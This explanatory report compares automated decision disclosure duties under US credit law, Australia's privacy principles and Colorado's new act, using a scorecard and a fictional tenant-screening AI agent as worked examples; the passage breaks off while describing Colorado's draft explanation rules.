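# Automated decision disclosure laws outside Europe, and how they apply to AI agents

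## How scoring models and AI agents decide, and what disclosure laws ask

Automated decision-making (ADM) is the use of software to make all or a substantial part of a decision about a person. Lenders use it to accept or refuse loans, employers to sift job applicants, landlords to choose tenants, and public agencies to decide benefit claims. Many countries and US states now require the organisation behind such a decision to tell people that it uses software, what information the software takes in, or why a person got a particular result. These duties fall mainly on the deployer, the organisation that uses the system, and less on the developer that built it. Each law has a trigger, the legal test that determines whether the duty applies. A decision that meets the test is a covered decision under that law.

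The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation is the best-known law on disclosing automated decisions. Rules elsewhere developed separately, and one of the oldest, in US consumer credit, predates it by about four decades. Most of these rules suit a program that performs one calculation on one set of facts. Organisations have since begun to give the same work to AI agents, which choose their own steps, so a notice designed for a single calculation may describe an agent's decision poorly.

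### A scorecard, worked through

A scoring model is a program that turns a fixed set of facts about a person into a number or class used to make a decision. The simplest kind is a scorecard. For example, a lender might give loan applicants up to 40 points for income, 35 for rental history and 25 for length of employment, and accept anyone who scores at least 60. It would refuse a loan to an applicant who scores 55.

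| Factor | Maximum | Applicant's points | Points lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Income | 40 | 15 | 25 |
| Rental history | 35 | 30 | 5 |
| Length of employment | 25 | 10 | 15 |
| Total | 100 | 55 | 45 |

To explain the refusal, the lender looks at where the applicant lost the most points. The applicant lost 25 points for income and 15 for length of employment, so the lender gives those two reasons.

The explanation is accurate but selective. The applicant missed the pass mark by five points, and five more points on any of the three factors would have reversed the result, including rental history, where a perfect record would have added exactly five. *The Hidden Assumptions Behind Counterfactual Explanations and Principal Reasons* (Barocas, Selbst and Raghavan, 2019) describes this as a general trait of such explanations: they present the features that someone deems most relevant and withhold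 the rest. The applicant loses little when there are only three factors, but the choice of what to leave out matters much more when there are several hundred.

### The duty to give reasons for refusing credit

US credit law has required reasons of this sort since the 1970s. Congress passed the Equal Credit Opportunity Act (ECOA) in 1974, initially to remedy discrimination against women. The duty to explain a refusal serves the same purpose, because a lender that must state its reasons will find it harder to act on a forbidden one. The federal Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) administers Regulation B, which contains the detailed requirements.

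Under the CFPB's *§ 1002.9 Notifications*, a lender must notify an applicant of its decision within 30 days of receiving a completed application. If it refuses a consumer, it must normally give them a written notice. The notice must either state specific reasons or tell the applicant that they can request the reasons within 60 days and receive them within 30 days of the request. The reasons must be the principal ones for the refusal. A lender cannot satisfy the rule by citing its internal policies or telling applicants that they "failed to achieve a qualifying score". For the applicant above, "you scored 55 and needed 60" would not be specific enough, but "income" and "length of employment" would be.

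The CFPB's official commentary, *Comment for 1002.9*, shows how much of this duty took shape around scorecards. When a lender refuses credit based on a score, the reasons it gives must relate only to factors the system actually scored, and it may not leave out any factor that was a principal reason. It must name a factor such as "age of automobile" even if the applicant cannot see what a car's age has to do with credit, but it need not explain how or why the factor counted against them. The agency thinks giving more than four reasons is unlikely to help. Its interpretation of a neighbouring rule, on applicants' age, also discusses lenders that keep separate scorecards for different age groups.

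The commentary is more exacting than the worked example about how a lender chooses which reasons to give. It names two acceptable methods. The lender can compare the applicant's points on each factor with the average for people who scored at or slightly above the pass mark, or with the average for all applicants. Neither method measures how far the applicant fell below the maximum. A lender may use another method if it gives substantially similar results.

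The choice of method can change the letter that the applicant receives. Suppose that people who only just pass this lender's scorecard average 14 points for income, 32 for rental history and 16 for length of employment, 62 in all. The refused applicant is one point above average on income, two below on rental history and six below on employment. The letter would now list employment and rental history as the reasons and omit income, the largest loss in the table. A lender that counts from the maximum because it is easier to explain therefore has to check that its reasons stay close to those the approved methods would give.

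Besides scorecards, Regulation B covers "judgmental systems," in which a loan officer reviews the file. The lender's reasons for refusing credit must then relate to the factors the officer actually reviewed. Where a lender combines a score with an officer's judgment, the reasons must come from the part the applicant failed. An applicant who passes the score but fails the officer's review must get the officer's reasons, even if the score used some of the same factors. If the score is neither a clear pass nor a clear fail and the officer then refuses, the reasons must come from both parts. If a single fact, such as a bankruptcy, leads to automatic refusal, the lender must name that fact. To follow these rules, the lender must be able to tell at which stage the application failed, which is easy when the lender designed the stages.

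If an application lacks papers the applicant could supply, the lender may write to ask for them, naming what it needs, setting a reasonable deadline and warning that it will otherwise give the application no further consideration. It may also refuse the application, but it can give "incomplete application" as the reason only if it lacks enough information to decide.

Lenders must still give specific and accurate reasons, although the CFPB has withdrawn some of its guidance on that duty. Its Circular 2022-03 told lenders that they could not use algorithms too complex for them to give such reasons. ABA Banking Journal's *CFPB to lenders* (2022) quoted the CFPB as saying that "the legal requirement is the same" whether a lender uses machine learning or conventional methods. The CFPB's *Withdrawn Guidance* lists this circular and Circular 2023-03, on the proper use of sample forms, among the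 documents withdrawn on 12 May 2025. The National Consumer Law Center, an advocacy organisation, notes in *Federal Agency Interpretation* that the agency withdrew 67 documents at once as a matter of policy on guidance and did not dispute the content of any. Withdrawing a circular does not change the regulation it interprets.

A CFPB rule of 22 April 2026, in effect since 21 July, removed the "effects test" from Regulation B. Under that test, a neutral-looking practice could count as discrimination because of its results. The CFPB summarises the change in *12 CFR Part 1002*, and the National Fair Housing Alliance has sued to have the rule struck down. The rule left refusal notices unchanged, according to NCLC's *CFPB Guts Core Equal Credit Opportunity Act Protections in Regulation B*. Replying to a congressional request for information in August 2026, NCLC (2026) argued that the existing notice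 duty already covers decisions made with AI. National Mortgage Professional's *CFPB Issues AI Underwriting Guidance On Adverse Action Notices* reports that the CFPB restated the duty in a Circular 2026-03 of 5 May 2026. Its number and subject closely resemble those of the withdrawn Circular 2022-03, so a drafter should confirm it with the agency before citing it.

States have also taken action over refusal notices. In 2025 the student lender Earnest agreed to pay Massachusetts $2.5 million in a settlement that covered its AI lending models (Massachusetts Attorney General's Office, *AG Campbell Announces $2.5 Million Settlement With Student Loan Lender*). The state alleged, among other things, that Earnest sent refusal notices that were inaccurate and didn't give specific reasons (ABA Banking Journal, 2025).

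### How an AI agent works through a case

An AI agent starts from a goal instead of a formula. It is built around a language model, a program trained on a very large body of text to predict what text comes next. Ordinary software connects the model to tools such as search, email or databases.

A fictional letting company has 10 flats to fill and tells its AI agent, in everyday language, to find suitable tenants in line with its letting policy. The agent's model writes a plan, perhaps to check each file for missing papers, then look up records, then compare the applicants. Next it produces a tool call, a short piece of structured text that names a tool and the details to send to it. The surrounding software carries out the call and adds the result, such as an applicant's reply, a court record or an error message, to the model's input. The model uses this longer input to produce its next step,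 which may depart from the plan. The loop continues until the model produces a final answer or reaches a limit that the company has set.

A scorecard gives 55 to the same three facts every time, but an agent may take different steps each time it handles the same file. A language model assigns probabilities to many possible continuations, and the software usually picks one partly at random. Even with that randomness switched off, small numerical differences between computers can change the choice between continuations with similar probabilities. A database that responded in one run may time out in the next. The order of the files also matters if earlier applications are still in the agent's working text, and the developer may have updated the model between runs.

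Small differences also build up, because each step becomes part of the input to the next. Suppose an agent takes ten steps on a file and, at each step, has a 95% chance of making the same choice as in its first run, independently of the other steps. The chance that a second run matches the first at every step is 0.95 to the tenth power, or about 60%. Many of the runs that diverge will still reach the same result, but some will not. In one run the agent might email an applicant to ask for a recent payslip, while in another it might accept the old payslip and go straight to the records, so the applicant never risks missing a deadline to reply.

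PYMNTS's *Fed’s AI Warning Puts Banks’ Credit Denials Under Scrutiny* (2026) explains that a borrower refused after a check of rental history has different rights depending on how the lender got the record. A lender that relied on a consumer report must identify the company that supplied it. So if a lender's agent asks the applicant for the record in one run and buys a report in another, the lender owes a different notice in each case. Under the CFPB's commentary, naming the supplier does not satisfy the separate duty to give reasons.

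### What happened to 400 applications

The letting company receives 400 applications for its 10 flats. The agent asks applicants for missing papers and closes 120 files that remain incomplete. It looks up records and a tenant score that the company buys for each of the other 280 applicants, then ranks the applicants. It recommends 10 to a manager, who accepts 9 and replaces 1 with another applicant from the ranking.

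| What became of the application | Number | Did a person look at the file? |
|---|---|---|
| Agent closed it as incomplete | 120 | No |
| Agent ranked it, and it went no further | 269 | No |
| Agent recommended it, manager accepted it | 9 | Yes |
| Agent recommended it, manager replaced it | 1 | Yes |
| Manager chose it from the ranking instead | 1 | Yes |

People therefore looked at 11 files. The company refused 390 applicants, and no person saw the files of 389 of them. The manager played a real part, since changing one recommendation in ten takes some attention, but nearly all of that attention went to people who got a flat. The only refused applicant who received human review, meaning reconsideration of a result by a person with the knowledge and authority to change it, was the one the manager turned down.

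Some of these results are emergent, which here means that no single step or written rule determines them. The company had no written rule to refuse 389 people unseen. That number resulted from the agent's requests for papers, the replies, the ranking and the manager's habit of opening only the files put forward. An individual refusal can be emergent too. An applicant may rank fortieth because of a record the agent happened to look up, the weight the model gave it, and the strength of the other 279 files. With fewer good competitors, the same application might have won a flat. By contrast, the scorecard applicant's score of 55 is below 60 whoever else applies.

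The agent also uses a bought-in tenant score, which a scoring model produces. The score's supplier may be able to list the factors behind it as clearly as the lender did, but that list would not show how much the score counted in the ranking.

### Four kinds of disclosure

Disclosure laws outside Europe ask for information at four points, and many combine several of them.

A standing statement is a general public description of an organisation's automated decisions, for example in its privacy policy. Because it doesn't cover individual cases, a lender with a scorecard can write one once and revise it when the scorecard changes. The letting company could just as easily state that its software checks files, consults records and a purchased score, and ranks applicants. It would have more trouble listing every kind of information the agent might use, because the agent partly decides what to use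 case by case.

A pre-decision notice tells a person that an organisation will use software to decide about them, early enough for them to send better evidence, ask for an alternative where the law offers one, or go elsewhere. The notice is harder to time for an agent than for a scoring model. The lender's model calculates the score at one moment, after the applicant has supplied everything, but the letting agent begins sorting people when it first checks their papers. A notice that arrived with the ranking would come too late for 120 of them.

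An outcome explanation tells one person, after the decision, why they got their result. The long-established example is the US credit notice, which gives the facts that counted. European law focuses more on the logic of the system and requires "meaningful information" about it. According to *What Colorado's amended AI law means for banks* (Crosman, 2026), the state's law will require banks to disclose their use of AI, show people the data behind a refusal and give them a way to correct it. It takes effect on 1 January 2027. The letting company would need at least three sorts of explanation: one for the 120 people whose files the agent closed, one for the 269 it ranked too low, and one for the applicant the manager turned down, for reasons only the manager can give.

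The remaining kind is a record that the organisation files with a regulator or keeps in case one asks. The affected person may never see it. Depending on the law, it may be an impact assessment, the results of a bias audit or the file on a single case. Regulation B has its own retention rules, which apply even when an applicant withdraws. For a scorecard, a copy of the card and the applicant's three facts are enough to reconstruct the decision years later. An agent may take different steps if it is run again, so the letting company would have to save the instructions, the model version, and each tool call and its result from the original run. Without that log, neither the company nor an inspector could establish why the agent closed a particular file.

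## Australia: automated decisions in the privacy policy

Australia's federal law requires only the standing statement. From 10 December 2026, an organisation that uses software to make or shape important decisions about people must describe those decisions in its privacy policy. The duty is in three new clauses of the Australian Privacy Principles (APPs), the rules on personal information in the Privacy Act 1988. Parliament added the clauses, APP 1.7 to 1.9, in 2024 and gave organisations two years to prepare. The Privacy Act applies to federal agencies, businesses that turn over more than A$3 million a year and some others.

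The Office of the Australian Information Commissioner (OAIC) enforces the Act. Under the OAIC's *APP Guidelines APP 1 Open and transparent management of personal information* (2025), the duty applies to every decision made on or after the starting date, even if the program or the data is older. A lender that installed its scorecard in 2015 and still uses it must describe it in its privacy policy.

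### Three conditions, three statements

The statutory text appears in the OAIC's *Automated Decision-Making Transparency Obligation (APP 1)* (2026), an issues paper of 18 May. The trigger has three conditions, and all of them must hold:

1. The organisation has arranged for a computer program to make a decision, or to do something "substantially and directly related" to making it.
2. One could reasonably expect the decision to affect a person's rights or interests significantly.
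3. The program uses personal information about that person in doing so.

The privacy policy must then state:

- the kinds of personal information that such programs use
- the kinds of decisions that programs make on their own
- the kinds of decisions that people make after a program has done something substantially and directly related to them.

Suppose an Australian lender's scorecard refuses everyone below 60 points and passes the rest, with their scores, to a loan officer. The lender's privacy policy would list income, rental history and length of employment as the information the software uses, refusals below the pass mark as decisions it makes alone, and the officer's decisions as ones it informs. The lender would not have to tell a refused applicant their score, the pass mark or the factor that lowered their score most. The American rules described above instead require the lender to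 give each refused applicant the principal reasons, but not to publish a general description.

Under APP 1.9, refusing or failing to decide counts as a decision, so an organisation cannot avoid the duty by letting its software leave an application unanswered. The letting company would find it hard to keep its 120 closed files out of the policy on the ground that nobody refused them. Decisions that benefit people also count, so the duty covers approvals as well as refusals.

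A significant effect is one that is more than trivial and could considerably change a person's circumstances. The OAIC lists areas that will generally qualify, including housing, employment, credit, healthcare, education, telecommunications and essential utilities. In other areas, whether an effect is significant can depend on the person. In one of the OAIC's hypothetical examples, a rideshare company's software suspends customers' accounts. Most customers would find this a nuisance, but it could significantly affect a customer who needs the service to reach medical appointments. Because the company publishes one privacy policy for everyone, it has to write the policy with that customer in mind.

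### "Substantially", "directly" and "arranged for"

"Computer program" has its ordinary, wide meaning, which covers fixed rules, machine learning, chatbots and spreadsheets. The phrase "substantially and directly related" narrows the duty. Under the government's explanatory memorandum to the 2024 bill, a program's contribution is substantial if it is a key factor in helping a person to decide, and direct if it has a direct connection with the decision.

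The issues paper illustrates the test with Microsoft Excel. Suppose a domestic violence crisis line uses a formula to score callers, and the score is a key factor in the order in which staff respond to them. The formula is both substantially and directly related to the decision, so the duty applies. If the formula only works out a caller's age from a date of birth, the OAIC accepts that it may be directly related to a decision but says it is not substantially related. The duty also does not apply to a formula that only adds up numbers.

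The score seems to differ from the age because it adds an assessment of the caller to the decision, while the age formula restates a fact that the caller supplied. Reliance cannot explain the difference, since staff might trust the age as completely as the score. *Automated decision making transparency under the Privacy Act*, a guide by the law firm Gilbert + Tobin, similarly distinguishes scores or rankings from mere arithmetic or word processing.

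The organisation that has "arranged for" a program to make or assist its decisions must write the statement, even when another company runs the program. An employer that buys an AI system to rank job applicants has arranged for it. A company that develops and hosts approval software but does not use it for its own decisions may merely be operating it. An employer also "arranges" when it permits staff to draft performance assessments in an AI chat tool and those assessments determine promotions. That example depends on the employer's permission, and it leaves open what happens when an employee uses such a tool against instructions.

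### The aged-care chatbot

The issues paper put several fictional cases to the public. The most useful one for AI is about a National Aged-Care Insurance Agency, whose staff decide whether elderly people qualify for support. To save time, they have a chatbot called GPTea summarise each applicant's profile and recommend an outcome. Staff always have oversight and make the final decision based on the recommendation. The OAIC asked whether the chatbot's work was substantially and directly related to the decisions.

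The OAIC reported receiving more than 80 submissions from banks, unions, insurers, software companies, government bodies and private individuals. In *Automated Decision Making Transparency Obligation (APP 1)* (2026), the Law Council of Australia, which represents the legal profession, said the agency's use of GPTea appeared to meet the test because staff based their decisions on its recommendation. The Law Council thought the link between GPTea and the decision would be weaker if GPTea only pointed staff to documents to read or issues to investigate. It added that whether a person or a machine wrote the material may matter less if an official genuinely engages with it.

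Australia already assesses older people with a real tool similar to the fictional one, the Integrated Assessment Tool, in which an algorithm sets each applicant's funding band. Lawyers who act for older clients told the Law Council that caseworkers have little authority to depart from the result, although the legislation names the caseworkers as the decision-makers. The responsible government department received 414 formal requests for review of the tool's outcomes between 1 November 2025 and 23 January 2026. The Law Council asked the OAIC to state explicitly whether the tool falls within APP 1.7.

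### How the September guidance settled it

The OAIC announced its final guidance on 30 September 2026 in *New resources on transparency for use of AI and automated decision-making* (2026). The full version is *Chapter 1 APP 1 Open and transparent management of personal information*, and a shorter fact sheet covers APP 1.7 to 1.9. The full guidance omits the fictional agency and the real assessment tool, but its answer to the chatbot question is fairly clear. A decision can fall within the duty even when a person reviews the program's output, and the output can be advisory or determinative. The OAIC lists five factors for organisations to weigh, each with an example.

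| Factor | Example | What points towards disclosure |
|---|---|---|
| Reliance on the output | A bank's program gives loan applicants a risk score | The loan officer almost always follows it |
| Human override | A marketplace's program suspends sellers who have not paid commission | Staff can reverse a suspension but rarely do |
| Advice or determination | A college's program ranks scholarship applicants | The panel considers the ranking, though it may ignore it |
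| Explanation available to staff | An insurer's program rejects a claim | The claims officer cannot see what led to the rejection |
| Place in the workflow | A rental company's program scores applicants' suitability | The score appears on the employee's assessment screen |

The closest comparison to the aged-care staff is the scholarship panel. Its members can disregard the ranking, but the OAIC still treats the ranking as substantially and directly related to their decision because they take it into account. GPTea's recommendation would qualify for the same reason, as would the tenant score that the letting company buys, which closely resembles the rental example.

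That reading sets a lower threshold than the explanatory memorandum does. A "key factor" sounds like something that carries real weight, whereas the scholarship panel only has to consider the ranking. The OAIC also adopts a definition of "substantial" from a 1979 Federal Court case, in which the word means real and not nominal. An organisation could argue that a ranking its panel glances at and usually departs from is not a key factor. A court might agree, since the guidance is not binding, as Rountree, Bloch and colleagues (2026) point out in *Automated decision-making transparency*, written for the law firm Allens. But the argument is seldom worth having, because disclosing the ranking only requires adding a sentence to a web page.

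How the duty applies to AI summaries is less settled than how it applies to recommendations. HopgoodGanim Lawyers' *The looming December 2026 privacy changes*, which draws on the fact sheet, advises that using AI to summarise a document will not generally trigger the duty unless the organisation uses the summary to make or substantially inform a significant decision. An official who reads the summary instead of the file is plainly using it that way, but it is less clear whether one who reads both is.

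The OAIC also asked about two commercial cases in its issues paper. In one, an online shop charges a customer in a wealthy postcode A$100 for a book that costs a friend elsewhere A$35. In the other, a job site shows an engineering vacancy mainly to men, and a woman who is looking for such work never sees it. The OAIC asked at what percentage a price difference becomes significant, but the guidance does not set one. Under the guidance, personalised prices can have a significant effect when they apply to significant goods or services, and targeted advertising can have one when it limits access to jobs.

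The job advertisement is a harder case because nobody at the job site or the employer decided anything about that woman in particular. The Law Council thought on balance that a decision had taken place. It acknowledged contrary reasoning in *Pintarich v Federal Commissioner of Taxation*, where a Federal Court majority considered that a reviewable administrative decision must involve a human mental process. That reasoning fits the privacy principles poorly, because APP 1.8 requires organisations to list decisions that programs make on their own, and the list would always be empty if only humans could make decisions.

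The OAIC's guidance does not mention AI agents, and uses the word "agents" only for people and firms that act on an organisation's behalf. The Governance Institute of Australia (2026) had asked the OAIC to limit "computer program" to software that works autonomously for people, whether as an agent or as an algorithm. It wanted to focus attention on decisions that no person oversees. The change would have centred the duty on agents and excluded most scorecards and spreadsheets. The OAIC kept the wide meaning, so an agent is a computer program like any other. The guidance tells organisations to consider which part of the process a program was used for and which sources of information it drew on, but every example has one program producing one kind of output. Before the guidance appeared, Clarke, Dawson and colleagues (2026), of the law firm Johnson Winter Slattery, warned that "directly" may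 be hard to apply when a decision has several stages, as an agent's work usually does.

### What the affected person does not receive

The federal duty does not require organisations to notify individuals before or after a decision, so a person refused a flat or a loan may never learn from the organisation that software took part. It also gives no right to have the outcome explained, to contest it, or to have a person reconsider it. The OAIC calls the duty "less onerous" than Western Australia's.

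Principle 10 of Western Australia's Privacy and Responsible Information Sharing Act 2024 has applied to the state's public sector since 1 July 2026. A body that uses automated decision-making (ADM) and personal information to make significant decisions about people must, among other things, notify them, tell them on request how it uses the software, and let them ask for human intervention. A tenant who applies to a state housing body in Perth can therefore expect to be told if software is involved and can ask for a person to step in. The rule doesn't cover private letting companies, so their applicants have only the privacy policy to rely on.

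Europe's main rule on automated decisions applies only to decisions software makes alone, so the Australian trigger is wider. Unlike the Australian reform, European law also gives people the right to human review and to contest the decision. The Law Council pointed this out when it disputed the OAIC's remark that the reform brought Australia into line with comparable jurisdictions.

Other Australian laws fill part of the gap. People can ask under the Privacy Act to see and correct the information an organisation holds about them. They can complain of unlawful discrimination and can often challenge a government decision before a tribunal, a court or the Ombudsman. The insurance industry's code lets customers see information that an insurer relied on. These routes are available whether or not software played a part, but a person has to know enough about the decision to choose one. The OAIC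 hopes the privacy policy will give people that knowledge. In its guidance, it asks organisations to word their statements so that people can challenge the information and the decision, although APP 1.7 to 1.9 create no procedure for doing so.

### Commercial secrets and penalties

Organisations may leave "commercial-in-confidence" information out of their privacy policies. This exclusion comes from an addendum to the explanatory memorandum, not the text of APP 1.7 to 1.9. The OAIC limits it to information whose release could harm the organisation's commercial interests, so commercial value alone is not enough. A company cannot use the exclusion to hide the fact that it uses a program to make decisions about people.

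Little in the required statement is secret. The app industry's trade body, ACT (2026), urged the OAIC not to make companies disclose proprietary information such as training data. APP 1.8 requires three lists covering the kinds of personal information and the kinds of decisions. It does not mention training data, source code, weights or pass marks, so a company that withholds any of the lists as secret will need to justify doing so.

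Section 13K of the Privacy Act sets penalties for specific failings in privacy policies, including breaches of APP 1.7. The OAIC can issue an infringement notice, which is a fine without a court case, or a compliance notice, which orders a correction (Johnson Winter Slattery, 2025). *Your privacy policy is now a penalty exposure*, an adviser's essay (Neely, 2026), puts the maximum fine at A$66,000 and notes that the OAIC need not show a complaint, a data breach or any harm. The OAIC (2026) announced its first notices of both kinds on 3 December, a week before the new duty began to apply.

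Fines for incomplete privacy policies are easy to administer because an inspector can check a policy from a desk. It is harder to detect when a policy leaves out a program that nobody outside the company knows about.

### Too thin or too wide

Critics object to the duty for opposite reasons. The Law Council considers it too weak, arguing that most people do not read privacy policies and that those who do often have to accept the terms to get the service. A policy may offer no practical protection to someone with a cognitive impairment or limited English. The Law Council also predicted in 2024 that organisations would comply with one generic sentence saying that a computer program may use whatever an applicant provides to help process the application, which would tell readers almost nothing.

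The final guidance partly answers that last objection. An organisation may group similar decisions together, but the detail must mean something to a reasonable person, and the policy must make clear where a program uses sensitive material such as health records or biometric templates. The OAIC suggests that a company running many fraud checks can say that it uses a range of fraud-prevention technologies, list the information they process, such as identity details, location and IP addresses, and explain that the checks may lead it to permit, flag or deny access to an account. This description is more detailed than the generic sentence, but it is still the same for every customer.

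Sinha (2026), in *Australian businesses seek clarity on scope of obligations in ADM guidance*, reported for the news service MLex that business groups wanted a risk-based approach and feared that a loose reading of the duty would cover a wide range of technologies. BSA, which represents software companies, asked the OAIC to state that using software, analytics or AI features in ordinary operations does not by itself trigger the duty. By contrast, DECA (2026), a body for digital businesses, supported a broad, technology-neutral reading that would include simple rules-based systems.

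The best argument for a light duty is that it makes a wide trigger workable. If every Excel score that influenced a significant decision required a personal letter, people would get so many that they would soon ignore them, as they do privacy policies. A single public document takes little work to extend, so organisations have little reason to argue about borderline programs. Journalists, unions, tenants' advocates and the regulator can also compare one company's policy with another's, and the Law Council itself accepts that a policy can show an informed reader when automated decisions occur.

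The argument is weaker for decisions about housing, income or care, where the person affected may have no advocate and little time to act. OAIC research found that 89% of Australians believe they should have the right to know when someone uses their personal information in ADM that could affect them. A general statement on a website informs only people who look for it. For high-stakes decisions, Western Australia's combination of notice, information on request and human intervention is better, and its cost is easier to justify because there are fewer such decisions.

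### Robodebt and the rules for government

The Law Council's preferred remedy is a binding framework for government decisions, and its main example is a scheme known as Robodebt. The scheme automatically claimed back welfare payments by averaging a person's yearly income across every fortnight and comparing the result with what the person had reported. Someone who earned a year's wages in six months could appear to have hidden income in the other six. The government wrongly assessed at least 450,000 people as owing money, according to *Push for path to appeal computer determined health care* (2026) by Kate Chaney, an independent member of parliament. A royal commission found in 2023 that the scheme was unlawful.

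A statement like the one APP 1.8 requires would have done little to expose it. The agency could have named the kind of information and the kind of decision by writing that it used income data to identify overpayments, without mentioning the averaging that made the debts wrong.

In recommendation 17.1, the commission asked the government to consider a consistent legal framework for automation in government services. The government accepted all 56 of the commission's recommendations outright or in principle, according to iTnews' *Gov considers automated decision-making laws*. The Attorney-General's Department's *Automated Decision-Making Reform* (2025) summarises a public consultation held from November 2024 to January 2025. In July 2026 the government named the framework among its AI safety priorities and put the Attorney-General in charge, according to Pollock (2026), in *Govt to develop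 framework regulating the use of ADM within federal agencies*.

Legislation must already expressly authorise any system that itself makes administrative decisions under it, according to the Office of Parliamentary Counsel's *Instructor Guidance Note—Automated decision making* (2026), which is written for officials who commission new laws. An agency whose staff make decisions using recommendations from a chatbot such as GPTea must disclose the chatbot under the privacy principles, but it can argue that it needs no special authority because the system does not make the decision.

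Chaney introduced the Automated Decision-Making (Safeguards and Transparency) Bill on 7 September 2026 to push the government to act faster. The Medical Republic's *No more Robodebt* (2026) reports that the bill would impose transparency, human oversight and rights of review across federal services, including aged care and disability support. The government is unlikely to support it. A spokesperson for the Attorney-General said the department was still consulting so that its own framework would be "appropriate, effective, and durable".

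## Colorado and California: notice before the decision and explanation after it

Australia's federal disclosure duty requires only a statement in a privacy policy, but Colorado and California will require more from 1 January 2027. When software helps to decide whether someone gets a job, a home or a loan, the organisation must tell that person beforehand and, in many cases, explain the result afterwards. Colorado's duties come from the Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189*, and California's come from regulations under the state's privacy law. Both use the term automated decision-making technology (ADMT), but they define it differently, and much of the software that Colorado covers will fall outside the California rules.

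Governor Jared Polis signed the Colorado act on 14 May 2026, with broad support from both parties, according to CBS News' *Colorado governor signs new AI regulation bill to replace 2024 law*. It replaces the state's 2024 AI Act, which was due to take effect on 30 June 2026 but never did.

### Which software and which decisions Colorado covers

The act defines ADMT as technology that "processes personal data and uses computation to generate output" that someone uses to "make, guide, or assist" a decision about an individual. The output can be a prediction, recommendation, classification, ranking, score or other information. Both a scorecard and the letting company's agent fit this definition.

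The definition of ADMT excludes calculators, databases, spell-checkers and spam filters. It also excludes spreadsheets that a person has to analyse and that use no machine learning or language model, so many of the Excel scores covered in Australia would not be covered in Colorado. A tool is not ADMT if an individual uses it solely to summarise, organise, translate, draft or route information for a person's administrative review. A general chatbot is excluded as long as nobody markets, configures or intends it for decisions of this kind and its acceptable-use policy forbids that use. An employee who pastes ten CVs into such a chatbot and asks for a ranking seems to intend it for such a decision, so the employer probably could not rely on the exclusion.

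The act is clearer about summaries than the Australian guidance is. The duties do not apply if software only summarises a file for a person to review and produces no score, ranking, recommendation or other inference that materially influences the result. This distinction is harder to apply in practice, because a summary that omits an applicant's best reference can do as much damage as a low score.

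The duties apply only to a "consequential decision", meaning one about a person's access to, eligibility for, selection for or pay in one of seven fields:

- education
- employment
- buying or renting a home in Colorado
- financial and lending services
- insurance
- healthcare
- essential government services and public benefits.

A decision to offer someone different prices or terms also counts if the difference is likely to limit, delay or effectively deny their access. Routine scheduling, customer-service triage, fraud prevention and advertising do not count. Colorado's duty therefore does not cover the engineering vacancy that a job site shows mainly to men, although the Australian duty can.

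For the duties to apply, the software's output must "materially influence" the decision. The output must be more than a minimal factor in making the decision, and it must affect the outcome, for example by narrowing the options, ranking or scoring people, recommending a result or "otherwise meaningfully altering how a consequential decision is made". That last phrase makes the second requirement considerably easier to meet, because a ranking can change how a manager reviews applications without changing whom the manager picks. Incidental, trivial and clerical uses do not count.

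Everyone subject to such a decision should get notice beforehand, but the deployer owes an explanation only to a person who has an "adverse outcome". An adverse outcome is a decision that denies, ends, revokes or materially reduces someone's access to an opportunity or service. It can also be an offer on materially worse terms than similar people receive, if those terms are likely to limit, delay, effectively deny or otherwise fundamentally change access. A refused tenant has an adverse outcome, and a tenant charged twice the usual deposit may have one.

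### Each duty and its deadline

| Duty | Who owes it | When |
|---|---|---|
| Pre-decision notice | Deployer | Before the software influences the decision |
| Outcome explanation | Deployer | Within 30 days after the decision, if the outcome is adverse |
| Instructions for correcting data | Deployer | On request after an adverse outcome |
| Human review | Deployer | On request after an adverse outcome, where commercially reasonable |
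| Documentation of the software | Developer | From 1 January 2027, with notice of material updates within a reasonable time |
| Records | Both | Kept for three years, from the decision (deployer) or from the record's creation (developer) |

The pre-decision notice can be short. It must state clearly and conspicuously that the deployer uses covered ADMT in a decision affecting the person, and explain how to get more information. A prominent public notice is enough if it is close to the point where people apply, such as a link beside an application form. The notice can use the same wording for everyone, as a privacy policy does, but applicants are much more likely to see it than a privacy policy.

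In the outcome explanation, the deployer must describe the decision and the software's role in plain language. It must also offer a simple way to request the software's name, version and developer, and the types, categories and sources of personal data used. Finally, it must explain the person's rights to correction and human review. The act's text does not mention reasons. On its own, the text would allow a deployer to tell an applicant that software ranked the applications and a manager chose from the ranking, without explaining why the applicant ranked low.

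The right to correction covers factual errors in the data, but not opinions, predictions or scores. A tenant can therefore have a wrong eviction record corrected but cannot demand a better tenant score. The correction helps the tenant only if someone then reconsiders the decision.

That is the purpose of human review, and the act sets a demanding standard for it. The reviewer must be trained for the task, have authority to change the decision, consider the available relevant primary evidence and not default to the software's output. The reviewer must also have enough information to understand the output's purpose and limitations, the kinds of data that went into it and the main factors behind it. But the deployer has to offer human review only "to the extent commercially reasonable", a phrase the act does not define. If all 390 people refused by the letting company asked for a review and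 each review took half an hour, the work would take 195 hours, or about five working weeks for one employee. The company could plausibly argue that this is not commercially reasonable.

Developers must tell deployers about the software's intended uses, known harmful uses and limitations, the kinds of data used to train it, and how to monitor it and review its output. They must also supply the information deployers need for their explanations. These duties apply only where the developer marketed, configured, sold or licensed the software for such decisions. A company that builds its own tenant-selection agent on a general-purpose language model may therefore get little of this information from the model's developer.

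A lender whose federal refusal notice already contains what Colorado requires need not send a second one. Healthcare and insurance are covered fields, but much of the work in both is subject to lighter or separate requirements. Insurers subject to the state's existing rules on algorithms automatically comply in their insurance business. Most healthcare bodies under the federal health privacy law owe patients only a general notice about advanced technologies, plus specific disclosures when ADMT determines eligibility for financial assistance.

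Only the state's Attorney General can enforce the act, so a refused applicant cannot sue under it. If a breach can be fixed, the Attorney General must give the organisation 60 days to fix it before taking action, unless the organisation broke the law knowingly or repeatedly. This requirement expires on 1 January 2030.

### What the draft rules would add to the explanation

The legislature told the Attorney General to adopt rules on explanations and individual rights by the day the act takes effect. The first draft, the Colorado Department of Law's *Automated Decision-Making Technology & Conversational Artificial Intelligence Service Rules* (2026), would require the deployer to state specific principal reasons for an adverse outcome, which the act's text does not. "Credit score and length of employment" would be specific enough, but a reference to the deployer's internal standards would not.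 This requirement is very similar to the American credit notice, including the duty to name any single fact that led to automatic refusal, and the rules would extend it to housing, jobs and education.

In some respects the draft is stricter than the credit rules:

- If a reason rests on an inference, the deployer must identify the inference and the data behind it. The draft's example is a job applicant rejected because of a guess about their socioeconomic status, which the software drew from their work history and location.
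- If a reason rests on a score, the deployer must disclose the score. In another example, a tenant learns that a risk score of 82 out of 100 for likely property damage led to a higher deposit.
- If information was missing, the deployer must say so and list what it would need to decide. It does not have to accept the missing papers unless the person asks for human review.

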